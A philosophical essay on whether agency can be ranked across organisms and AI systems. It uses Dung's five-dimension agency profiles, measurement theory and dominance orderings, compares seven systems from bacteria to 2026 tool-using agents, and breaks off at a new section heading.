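# Can agency be ranked across systems, or only partly compared?

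## What it means to say that one system has more agency than another

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting. Philosophers and biologists study it in people and other animals, some also study it in single cells, and AI researchers now routinely call certain computer programs "agents". People in all these fields speak of agency as a matter of degree, and hardly anyone disputes that a dog has more of it than a bacterium. The bacterium swims toward food and away from harmful chemicals. The dog also looks for food and avoids harm, and it learns who feeds it, remembers where it buried a bone, and can forgo one thing to get another. Whatever agency turns out to involve, it is hard to name a part of it that the bacterium has more of.

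A honeybee leaves the hive without instruction, searches for flowers across open country, learns which ones are worth visiting, and finds its way home. A chess engine can do none of this, but it can work out long sequences of moves to win a game, though only on a chessboard and only once somebody has started it. One can reasonably argue that either has more agency than the other. One can also reply that the question of which has more agency has no answer, but this reply is harder to interpret because people who give it may mean quite different things.

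### A modest notion and a demanding one

Agency is hard to compare partly because the word has stronger and weaker senses. In the weakest, a system has agency if it pursues goals in even a very thin sense. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* counts a system as minimally goal-directed when it aims for certain states of its body or surroundings in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. "Aims for" implies nothing about an inner life. Dung takes the idea from Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if ascribing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A table fails this test because it does not move. A pocket calculator also fails, though less obviously, because there is no state it keeps seeking or maintaining. Saying that it wants to get its sums right is therefore not useful. All living things pass, including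 bacteria. So does a chess engine, because crediting it with the goal of capturing the queen can help people understand its moves.

The demanding notion of agency is acting for reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard conception of agency ties action to intention, and the standard theory explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it. For example, a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. On Dung's account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them in that light. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting both conditions. Humans qualify, and perhaps some intelligent animals do too.

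Philosophers have mostly started with demanding forms of agency. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that anyone who takes human intentional action as the model finds it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms. A bacterium, for example, can then be described only by what it lacks.

At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency, as Facal (2026) records in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds reflection on those beliefs and desires and the capacity to revise them for reasons. Because each level requires everything the level below it does and something more, we can use the levels to compare systems at different levels, but not two systems at the same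 level.

The choice of notion can also change which systems count as having agency. Someone who reserves the word for acting for reasons may say that neither the bee nor the engine has any. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who spoke on the same panel as Sebo, argued that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas people assign AI systems their goals. On that view the engine has no agency, though the bee may, while on the minimal notion both have some. Two people who disagree about the bee and the engine may therefore be using one word for two capacities, and they can resolve the disagreement by saying which capacity they mean. It is harder to resolve when they agree on a notion and agree that both systems have some agency, but still cannot say which has more.

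### Seven test cases

Seven systems are enough to show most of the difficulties. Four are alive: the bacterium and the honeybee introduced earlier, a scrub jay, and a person with locked-in syndrome. The scrub jay is a bird of the crow family that hides food and comes back for it later, which has made it popular with researchers who study planning in animals. People with locked-in syndrome are awake and thinking but can move only their eyes, which they use to communicate. They want and decide as other people do but have lost nearly every means of acting without help.

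The chess engine is the simplest of the three artificial cases. The other two both involve a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The first is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which, as Dung observes, does nothing until someone sends it a prompt and then produces text. The second is a tool-using agent, in which developers put a model inside a larger program that lets it use tools, for instance to search the web or run code, and work step by step toward a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that humans still mostly set the end goal of such systems, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, while the system forms the sub-goals and plans. The same model can serve in both roles, in which case the chatbot and the agent differ only in the set-up around it.

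### Is it an agent, is it more of one, and how much more?

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap sorted scientific concepts into three kinds. A classificatory concept puts things into classes, such as warm and cold. A comparative concept relates one thing to another, as "warmer than" does. A quantitative concept gives each thing a number, as temperature does. Carnap imagined the language of heat developing in that order, and thought science often, though not always, replaces cruder concepts with finer ones. For agency, the corresponding questions are whether something is an agent, whether it is more of an agent than something else, and how much agency it has.

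Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, uses nationality as an example of a classification without an order, since it divides people into classes but puts no class above another. A test for being an agent may also classify systems without ordering them. Dung's test, minimal goal-directedness, separates the bacterium from the table quite clearly, but it does not rank the bacterium against the bee, because both pass. Chai and Railton accept as agents both the larva of a sponge, which swims toward light, dodges threats and looks for a place on the reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. But beyond the most basic forms, they advise against ranking agents on a single scale. They still allow some comparison, since they also write that evolution produced agents with "much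 higher agential profiles".

An order need not include amounts. Sider's *measurement theory notes* contrast the statement that Smith has more wit than Jones with the statement that Smith has twice the wit of Jones. Anyone who knows both people can assess the first, but knowing them is not enough to assess the second, because it is unclear what half of Smith's wit would be.

Michell explains why this can happen. The psychologist Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that the scale did not measure intelligence and gave only "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" next to it. In Michell's reconstruction of the meaning, the steps between degrees of a true quantity are all of one kind, so a metre added to ten metres is the same length as a metre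 added to a hundred. Other attributes have an order in which the steps differ in kind. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because its guards are better trained. The prisons can be ranked, but there is no common unit for how much more secure one is than another. Michell calls such an attribute a heterogeneous order and argues that we can rank things by it but cannot measure it.

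Agency could easily be an attribute of this sort. Suppose one system has more agency than a bacterium because it can learn, and another has more still because it can reflect on its reasons. The order would be real, but "three times as much agency" would mean nothing. The philosopher Henri Bergson held, by contrast, that wherever there is truly more and less, there must be a quantity. Michell's reply to views of this kind is that the word "more" cannot settle the question. Arguments can be more or less rigorous and songs more or less romantic, but in each case someone has to examine what the differences consist in before concluding that there is an amount to measure. Likewise, saying that one system has more agency than another does not show whether agency has a unit.

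### Rankings with and without gaps

Rankings can also be complete or partial. In a complete ranking, any item is higher than, lower than, or tied with any other. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked, without treating them as ties. In both kinds, if one item ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, the first must rank above the third.

Suppose Ann has a key to the front door of a building, Ben has keys to the front door and the office, Cara has keys to the front door and the laboratory, and Dan has keys to all three. We can say that one person has more access than another if the first can open every door the second can, and at least one more. Dan then has more access than everyone else, and Ann has less than everyone else. This partial ranking covers five of the six pairs. Ben and Cara can't be ranked because each can open a door that the other cannot.

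Ben and Cara are incomparable rather than tied. If they were tied, anyone with more access than one would also have more than the other. Suppose a fifth person, Eve, has the same keys as Ben plus one for a cupboard. She has more access than Ben but not more than Cara, since she still cannot get into the laboratory. Counting keys would give a complete ranking of the original four, with Ben and Cara tied at two, but that is a different comparison, and it treats the office and the laboratory as worth the same.

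The exact definition of the complete kind comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, and Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, use it to show when a ranking supports a scale. Hempel's "quasi-series" consists of a set of things and two relations, *P* for "precedes" and *I* for "ties with". Three conditions apply:

1. *I* behaves like sameness: everything ties with itself, ties run both ways, and things that tie with the same thing tie with each other.
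2. *P* carries over: if *a* precedes *b* and *b* precedes *c*, then *a* precedes *c*.
3. For any *a* and *b*, exactly one of these holds: *a* precedes *b*, *b* precedes *a*, or they tie.

People ordered by height satisfy all three conditions. Suppes and Zinnes prove that the items in any finite quasi-series can be given numbers that match their order. They group the items that tie and number the groups one at a time, starting with 0. The *n*th group gets *n* if it lies above all the earlier ones, −*n* if it lies below them all, and otherwise a number between those of its nearest neighbours among them. The result is an ordinal scale, which means its numbers represent only order.

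The construction needs the third condition because without it an item can have two nearest neighbours below it that are not ranked against each other, as Dan does with Ben and Cara. Any numbers assigned to Ben and Cara would be either equal or unequal, so they would imply a tie or a lead where there is neither. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes, for judgements of value, that even a purely ordinal measure is impossible when neither of two items is better and they are not equally good. The same holds for agency, so a single unranked pair is enough to rule out a faithful agency score.

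Hempel's third condition stipulates what an ordering must be like to support a scale. It doesn't settle whether "has more agency than" is such an ordering. Philosophers dispute comparability, the general thesis that under every "more than" relation, either one of any two things ranks above the other or they rank equally.

### Four things that "there is no answer" can mean

Someone who says there is no answer about the bee and the engine may mean that the question is ill-formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats a comparison as a relation between two items and a respect in which to compare them. Two careers may be easy to compare for financial security and hard to compare for sense of purpose, and some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense unless a respect is in view. Sometimes the respect is clear but does not apply, as in the entry's example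 of comparing the number four and the colour blue for tastiness. The question about the bee and the engine does name a respect, agency. To show that the question is ill-formed, one would have to show that "agency" is a label for several respects with no overall one among them, or that it does not apply to one of the pair.

A different claim is that the question makes sense and the answer is that neither system has more agency, but they are not equal either, as with Ben and Cara. Two such systems are incomparable in agency, a term that applies only if both have some. If this is right, "neither" is a complete answer, and further research into the bee would not improve it.

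Dung's position shows how easily the claim that a comparison is meaningless can be confused with the claim that neither system has more agency. Dung splits agency into five dimensions and denies that it is always meaningful to ask which of two systems has more. Yet Dung also says that the sentence "System A has higher agency than system B" is true if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Read strictly, this makes the sentence meaningful but false when each system is higher on at least one dimension. The bee would not have more agency than the engine, nor the engine more than the bee. Since the truth conditions state Dung's view more precisely, they support reading it as the claim that neither system has more.

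It may also be indeterminate which of two systems has more agency. If one balding man has fewer hairs and another has a larger bare patch, the first is balder by hair count and the second by area of bare skin. The ordinary meaning of "balder" doesn't determine which measure to use. If two systems are incomparable, neither has more agency than the other and they are not equal. If the comparison is vague, it is true that one of these relations holds, but there is no fact about which one. *How It All Relates*, a thesis on comparisons of value, argues that some hard cases are vague in this way and that none involves incomparability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes the philosopher John Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Both works concern what is better, so neither settles the matter for agency.

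Finally, a comparison may have an answer that nobody knows. Some animals choose an action by weighing the value of its likely outcome, while others repeat whatever has paid off before. Dung counts the former as a higher level of goal-directedness. Experimenters can distinguish the two by making a reward unappealing after an animal has learned to work for it, then checking whether the animal still does so. It is unclear how many species would pass this test. A comparison between two animals could therefore depend on a test that no one has run, and not knowing the result wouldn't show that the animals can't be ranked.

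Each diagnosis calls for a different response. An experiment can supply an unknown fact, but it cannot make a vague word precise. A definition can, but adopting one involves a choice that the word's existing meaning does not settle. If two systems are incomparable, the only remaining mistake is to insist that one has more agency. The following sections examine which of the four descriptions fits agency. The answer may vary from case to case, since what is true of the bee and the engine need not be true of the scrub jay and the person with locked-in syndrome.

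## Agency as a profile of five dimensions

Comparing the agency of a honeybee with that of a chess engine requires some view of what agency consists of. According to Dung, it consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, and a system can have more or less of each. Its levels on all five make up its agency profile, which one can picture as a point in a space with five axes. Researchers had already used a similar approach to study consciousness in animals.

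### The model: profiles of animal consciousness

*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) argues against ranking species on a single scale of consciousness. On its view, the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". Doctors often use such a scale for patients with disorders of consciousness, running from coma through deep and light sleep to full wakefulness. Critics had already objected that the medical scale hides important differences between patients, and species probably differ from one another even more. An elephant, for example, probably has much richer experiences of smell than a human and less detailed experiences of sight.

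"Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" proposes five dimensions instead of a single scale. Perceptual richness is the detail with which an animal consciously perceives things, and it needs a separate rating for each sense. Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's experiences vary in feeling good or bad. Unity is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective, and temporality is how far they join up over time. Selfhood is its awareness of itself as distinct from the world.

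Each dimension has its own evidence. Rats will enter a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and they tolerate lower temperatures when the solution is sweeter. This suggests that they weigh taste against cold in a common currency, which is evidence about evaluative richness but not about selfhood. Researchers can collect such results to build a profile for each species. Birch and colleagues sketch profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods such as octopuses, and describe all three as conjectures.

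They also set a standard for any list of dimensions. Two dimensions may be correlated, but they must not be the same thing under two descriptions. For instance, animals whose experience is unified over time may also tend to have a stronger sense of self, but an animal could conceivably have either without the other. Dung's list must meet this standard too. One advantage of the list is that researchers don't have to infer an animal's experience from its behaviour. Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definition of agency, because otherwise every dispute about which systems are conscious would also be a dispute about which are agents.

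### What the five dimensions measure

A bacterium has minimal goal-directedness because it reliably seeks some states and avoids others. The high level requires goal-directed control, which means weighing likely outcomes and not, as under habitual control, just repeating what has paid off before. The system keeps track separately of how valuable each outcome is and how likely each action is to produce it. It then combines the two into an expected value for each action:

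EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*, V(*o*) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The system takes the action with the highest total. A habitual system stores a learned value for the action but no record of the outcome that made it worth taking.

Outcome devaluation, the test described earlier, can distinguish goal-directed control from habit. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, and then offer the lever without any food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat under goal-directed control presses less because V(*o*) has fallen, whereas a rat acting from habit keeps pressing because the stored value of pressing has not changed. With an artificial system, researchers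 can also inspect the algorithm. The distinction matches one in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them. "Model-based" systems, which predict what their actions will lead to, are at the high end of this dimension.

Autonomy is the extent to which a being functions without deliberate outside intervention. A minimally autonomous system sets itself in motion. A computer-controlled opponent in a video game meets this standard because it keeps acting without anyone prompting it, while a television does not. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned about the world than on what its designer or genes supplied, and it can develop goals that nobody gave it. Dung's example is cats, which acquire new preferences over their lives. Testing for autonomy mostly means observing whether a system needs help to get started and whether its behaviour changes with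 experience.

The two levels of autonomy measure rather different things. The high level requires learning in addition to self-starting. A language model has learned an enormous amount, but as a plain chatbot it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, so its learning doesn't count toward its autonomy. One could reasonably split this dimension into self-starting and learning.

Dung takes efficacy from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which calls it directness of impact. A being is efficacious if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without anyone else's mediation. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information that a human then acts on. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it can act successfully on the physical world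 with no help or monitoring. Observers can see directly how much help a system needs. A language model that only produces text is at the bottom, and animals are at the top. Efficacy depends on independence rather than the size of the effect, so a bacterium can score as high as a bear. People with paraplegia lose no agency on this account, since they still have many ways of acting directly. People with locked-in syndrome have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, though Dung rates them high on the other dimensions.

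Planning, also from Chan and colleagues, is the degree to which a system can make decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or make predictions over a long period. A system plans minimally if it has learned to value some outcomes because they lead to others. An animal that built its nest by following a fixed, inherited sequence of steps would not qualify, however well the sequence worked. The further ahead a system can plan coherently, the higher it scores, with a bacterium at the low end and an adult human near the high end. Researchers can look for planning in a system's algorithm, as with the Go program AlphaGo, which simulates how a game might continue. They can also look at its training, since reinforcement learning rewards total return and so trains a system to give up some reward now for more later. Or they can observe whether it consistently puts distant goals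 ahead of small immediate gains. Scrub jays take the future into account when they decide where to store food. Birch and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning alone cannot explain such behaviour, though other researchers have criticised the evidence.

Dung requires planning to be learned. An older chess engine that searches many moves ahead using rules programmers wrote by hand would therefore get no credit for planning, while an engine that learned by playing would. Dung's reason is that planning should involve some flexibility. But the older engine already adapts its moves to new positions, so it is not obvious why it should matter where its abilities came from.

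Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons, the demanding notion of agency described earlier. It requires belief and reflection. For belief, Dung adopts criteria from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. A system's information must be separate enough from its motives that the system can use it for different ones. For example, an animal that knows where a rival feeds might use this knowledge to find food when hungry and to avoid a fight when injured. The information must also have some structure, such as a distinction between objects and their properties, and the system must revise it in light of new evidence.

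The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses a lower standard, arguing that model-based reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which is already a separate dimension. Evidence for more than such control would have to come from tests of belief and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thoughts. Researchers can also study AI systems' written reasoning and internal representations. Bacteria are at the bottom of this dimension and humans at the top.

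### Why goals come first

Dung holds that a system with no goals scores zero on the other four dimensions and is therefore not an agent. For example, a robot that selects its movements entirely at random can move without anyone starting or steering it, and can knock over a chair by itself. Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, the robot might behave autonomously and efficaciously, but still gives it zero on both dimensions. Real independence arguably means pursuing goals of one's own, and the robot has none.

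The definitions support this verdict more clearly for some dimensions than for others. Efficacy concerns the effects of goal-directed behaviour, so the robot lacks it by definition. It also lacks planning and intentionality, since one plans toward a goal and acts for reasons connected to one's goals. But autonomy is defined only as functioning without intervention, which the robot does, so Dung has to add a requirement to exclude it. The requirement is sensible, since a river also runs without intervention and hardly anyone would call it autonomous, but adding it is partly a decision about how to use the word.

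The requirement limits which profiles are possible. With four levels on each dimension, numbered 0 to 3, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If a system that scores 0 on goal-directedness must also score 0 on everything else, only 3 × 4⁴ + 1 = 769 remain. Dung treats the other four dimensions as conceptually independent, so a system could conceivably be high on any combination of them and low on the rest. For example, the chess engine plans but does not start itself, and the person with locked-in syndrome acts for reasons but lacks efficacy.

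Planning many steps ahead seems to require more than minimal goal-directedness. The system has to represent where its actions lead and how good the results would be, which is most of what goal-directed control involves. A little planning requires less goal-directedness, since a habitual learner can learn to wait when waiting is rewarded without representing what it is waiting for.

Dung requires only minimal goal-directedness for agency and counts both bacteria and language models as agents, arguing that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Other philosophers set the threshold elsewhere. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, count bacteria as agents but not current AI systems, whose objectives they regard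 as pre-programmed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent's actions to reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They exclude single-celled organisms on this basis and judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents either. They also hold that displaying some agent-like qualities is categorically different from having agency. Dung can accept a categorical line between agents and non-agents and still say that agents differ in degree, but where the line is drawn affects which systems there are to compare.

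### Language models since 2023

Dung's paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but its examples are language models from about 2023. Dung rated them as having no autonomy and no efficacy, but allowed that a model "augmented in some way" might do better. Such augmented models have since become common.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when new models were released, so Anthropic concludes that its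 models could work independently for longer than people let them.

Claude Code still waits for an instruction. Other agents that run on Anthropic's models periodically check a computer system's health, or watch an inbox and alert staff to urgent messages. Someone had to set them up, but nobody prompts each check. The same is true of the video-game opponent, which Dung counts as minimally autonomous, so these agents should count too.

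AI agents also have some efficacy. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic found some apparent human involvement in 73%. That puts most of the actions in Dung's low band, where a human supervises. In some of the rest, agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency on their own, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Dung reserves high efficacy for action on the physical world, but digital actions can now have more serious effects than physical ones, as when one agent empties a bank account and a robot moves a cup.

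Evidence on planning comes mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the time humans need for software tasks that a model completes with 50% probability, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's November 2026 update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

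A time horizon expresses how hard a task is in human working time, so it doesn't measure planning directly. A system might finish a long task by correcting its mistakes as it goes, without ever forming a long plan. Equal ratios don't mean equal progress either, since Fithian finds that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

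Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive. The evidence doesn't establish how far ahead these agents can plan in ordinary work, but it does show that Dung's description of a tool that waits for a prompt and returns text no longer fits them.

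### Seven illustrative profiles

The levels below are illustrative judgements based on Dung's criteria, not measurements. A system gets a 0 if it fails the minimal criterion, a 1 if it only meets that criterion, a 3 if it reaches the high level, and a 2 if it falls between 1 and 3. For intentionality, a 1 means that the system has beliefs but has not demonstrated an ability to reflect on reasons.

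| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Honeybee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrub jay | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chess engine | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1? |
| Tool-using agent (2026) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1? |

The numbers show only the order within each column. A 2 for planning is not equivalent to a 2 for autonomy, so adding up a row would be meaningless without further argument.

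Several entries depend on assumptions. The chess engine in this comparison learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It calculates the value of outcomes, as goal-directed control requires, but only in chess, so it gets a 2. The bee gets a 1 for goal-directedness because it is uncertain what controls its behaviour, and a devaluation experiment could raise that score. The chatbot and the tool-using agent may contain the same model, but the agent can detect that its code has failed and try something else, so ascribing a goal to it explains its behaviour in more situations. The question marks are there because language models can write out and revise reasons, but it is unclear whether those reasons are their own in Dung's sense.

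The agent's autonomy rating could be 2 if its training counts as its own learning rather than something its designers supplied. Someone who gives more weight to Naam's figures might also lower its planning rating from 3 to 2. The scrub jay would then score at least as high as the agent in every column, so a one-point change in one rating can change how two systems compare.

### The argument for several dimensions

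Dung's case against using just one dimension is brief. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People use the notion of agency to explain several different things.
2. No single dimension can do all of this explanatory work.
3. An account with only one dimension therefore leaves out information that some of the explanations need.

The notion of agency has several uses. Facal notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility, while philosophers typically do not separate agency from these. Dung discusses two further uses, in debates about moral status (which beings matter for their own sake) and in debates about whether AI systems might seek power at the expense of humans.

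These two uses also show why ranking systems on one dimension might not be enough, since different dimensions matter for each. If agency can give a being moral status, intentionality is a plausible source, because reflecting on one's interests and endorsing them is a way of caring about them. Efficacy seems irrelevant to moral status, since nobody thinks that people with locked-in syndrome matter less. But efficacy and autonomy are important for the danger from power-seeking, because people can stop helping a system that depends on their help. Planning matters for that danger too, but it is unclear whether reflection would make a system more or less dangerous.

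Even if a single ranking of agency would lose information, it doesn't follow that there is no such ranking. A week's average temperature leaves out most of the week's weather, but we can still rank weeks by it. The argument also assumes that one concept should cover all the dimensions. Someone could instead keep "agency" for one of them and use other words for the rest.

How serious this is depends on what an account of agency is for. Dung allows that the aim may be a useful concept, in which case the fact that five dimensions convey more counts strongly in their favour. If the aim is to discover what agency really is, this fact supports the five dimensions only if we also assume that a more useful account is more likely to be true. Dung does not choose between these aims.

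### Could goal-directedness be the whole of agency?

A monist, someone who believes that agency has only one dimension, can accept every rating in the table but hold that only goal-directedness is agency and that the other four dimensions are skills that serve it. These skills would help a system achieve its goals without making it more of an agent, just as a faster car gets a driver to more places without making them more of a driver. Dung's account gives the monist some support, because it makes the other four dimensions depend on goal-directedness and describes them as specifying a system's abilities for pursuing its goals.

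The monist is most convincing about efficacy. The table puts a person with locked-in syndrome below a bacterium on this dimension, but the illness seems to have taken away the person's means of acting and left their agency intact. A robot arm controlled by eye movements would immediately raise the person's efficacy without changing their mind or aims. Dung could answer that agency involves acting as well as having goals, and that the person can act much less without the arm. Both descriptions fit the facts, so this part of the disagreement is largely about how to use the word "agency".

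Planning is harder to treat as a mere skill. A skill helps a system reach goals it already has, whereas planning also affects which goals it can have. A creature that cannot look beyond the next minute cannot aim to survive the winter. Intentionality is even harder to treat as a skill, because reflecting on a goal may lead someone to give it up. High autonomy also involves developing new goals. The monist could count all these changes as part of goal-directedness, but then the single dimension would have several parts.

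A definition of agency as a single capacity can still involve several dimensions. Formosa and colleagues define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they use three criteria from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders to say what this requires: interacting with an environment, acting without constant external direction, and changing one's behaviour through experience. A system could do well on one of these and badly on another.

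The same can happen within Dung's first dimension, goal-directedness. Its minimal level concerns how reliably a system seeks certain states across many kinds of situation, and its high level concerns how the system selects its actions. The bee pursues its goals across varied terrain and weather, perhaps largely by habit. The chess engine calculates the value of outcomes, but only in chess. Even if agency consisted only of goal-directedness, the monist would have to decide whether range or calculation counts for more before ranking the two.

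## When one system is ahead in every respect

Some comparisons of agency don't depend on which dimension matters most. On the illustrative levels, a scrub jay equals a honeybee in efficacy and is higher on Dung's other four dimensions. People who disagree about whether planning matters more than autonomy can still agree that the jay has more agency, as long as they give every dimension some importance.

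On Dung's account, A has higher agency than B if it is at least equal on all dimensions and higher on some. In that case A dominates B. The economist Amartya Sen (1985) used the same relation in *The Standard of Living* to compare how well people live. One life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of something that makes a life good and no less of anything else that does. Sen pointed out that economists already relied on this reasoning in the Pareto principle, which ranks one state of society above another if somebody has more utility in it and nobody has less.

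Dominance always gives a consistent ranking. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. On every dimension, A is at least as high as B and B is at least as high as C, so A is at least as high as C. Wherever A is higher than B, it is also higher than C. The ranking is usually partial, because neither system dominates the other when A is higher on one dimension and B is higher on another.

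To check for dominance, researchers only need to know which system is higher on each dimension. They don't need to know by how much, or how to weigh a step in planning against a step in autonomy. Renumbering the four planning levels as 0, 1, 10 and 500 would therefore not change which systems dominate others.

### Eight pairs out of 21

None of the seven test systems dominates the scrub jay, the tool-using agent or the person with locked-in syndrome. The jay dominates the bee, which in turn dominates the bacterium. The jay and the agent both dominate the chess engine and the chatbot, while the person dominates only the chatbot.

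A system dominates every system that you can reach from it by moving down the lines. Eight of the 21 pairs are connected this way. The bee and the engine are not, because the bee is higher on autonomy and efficacy while the engine is higher on goal-directedness and planning. The count depends partly on uncertain ratings. If the chatbot turned out to have no beliefs, its level of intentionality would fall to 0, and the engine would dominate it too.

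The bacterium, the bee and the jay can all be ranked against one another, so every pair that can't be ranked includes either an artificial system or the person with locked-in syndrome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of cause and effect, find a similar pattern with a different list of eight dimensions, including how many options a system has, how much influence it has and how coherently it pursues a long-term goal. They judge a human more agentic than a fish, and a fish more agentic than a thermostat. But the Go program AlphaGo exceeds humans in coherence and has far fewer options, so it does not fit into that ranking.

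Some writers argue from dominance without using the term. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) ranks AI built on large general-purpose models above all other AI because it meets all four of the paper's conditions for agency more fully. If that is right, nobody has to decide which condition matters most. But a single exception defeats this kind of argument, and there is one on Dung's dimensions. A computer-controlled opponent in a video game acts without prompting, unlike a plain language model.

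### Is dominance the only way to have more agency?

Dung writes "if" and not "only if", so the condition gives one way for a system to have more agency than another and does not rule out others. The wording may be deliberate, since Dung uses "if and only if" shortly afterwards to explain what it takes for a system not to be an agent at all. But Dung also presents the condition as giving the sentence "definite truth conditions", and a rule that left 13 of 21 pairs undecided would hardly do that.

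If dominance is sufficient but not necessary for one system to have more agency than another, some further rule might rank the bee and the engine. If dominance is also necessary, they are incomparable, like Ben and Cara with their different keys, as are any other two agents with different profiles when neither dominates.

If one system must dominate another to rank above it, a shortfall on any single dimension prevents the ranking. A healthy adult human, with the top level on all five dimensions, dominates all seven test systems. If that person's efficacy were one level lower, they would no longer dominate even the bacterium.

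### A person who can move only their eyes

Dominance supports Dung's verdict that locked-in syndrome diminishes a person's agency, since the illness lowers their efficacy and leaves their other levels the same. Strangely, though, a person with the syndrome does not dominate a honeybee. The person is higher on goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and intentionality, but has almost no efficacy, while the bee has as much as the scale allows.

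Most people would still say that the person has more agency. Someone who can communicate only by eye movements can refuse a treatment, plan a book or give up an old ambition after thinking it over. A bee can do none of these things. If a system has more agency than another only when it is ahead in every respect, the common judgement is wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues use "agent" only for systems that act. This excludes a completely paralysed person but not someone with locked-in syndrome, who can still choose what to signal. Anyone who ties agency this closely to action may accept the result about the bee. But the rank of a person with locked-in syndrome would then depend on their equipment. A device that raised their efficacy to 1 would put them above the chess engine. At 2 they would also be above the tool-using agent, and at 3 above all six other systems.

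Someone else might take efficacy off the list. Sen notes that dominance has force only if the things on the list are relevant, and in *The Concept of Development* he gives an example of how much the list matters. Kerala was one of India's poorest states by income per head, yet it did better than any other state on many of the more important achievements, including long life and education. Its record looked less good once data on illness were included. Removing efficacy would put the person with locked-in syndrome above all six other systems and raise the number of ranked pairs from eight to 14. But the person's profile would then be the same before and after the illness, so we could no longer say that the illness had diminished their agency.

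The common judgement may also reflect a belief that the person matters more than the bee, rather than a view about agency. We can test this by imagining a machine with the person's profile but no consciousness, which Dung's account allows. The machine forms its own goals, plans years ahead and reflects on its reasons, but it can only flash a light to answer its operators' questions. Someone who thinks the machine does not matter morally could still credit it with more agency than a bee. If people were much less confident about the machine than about the person, that would suggest that moral concern had influenced their judgement of the person.

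### A large lead against a small one

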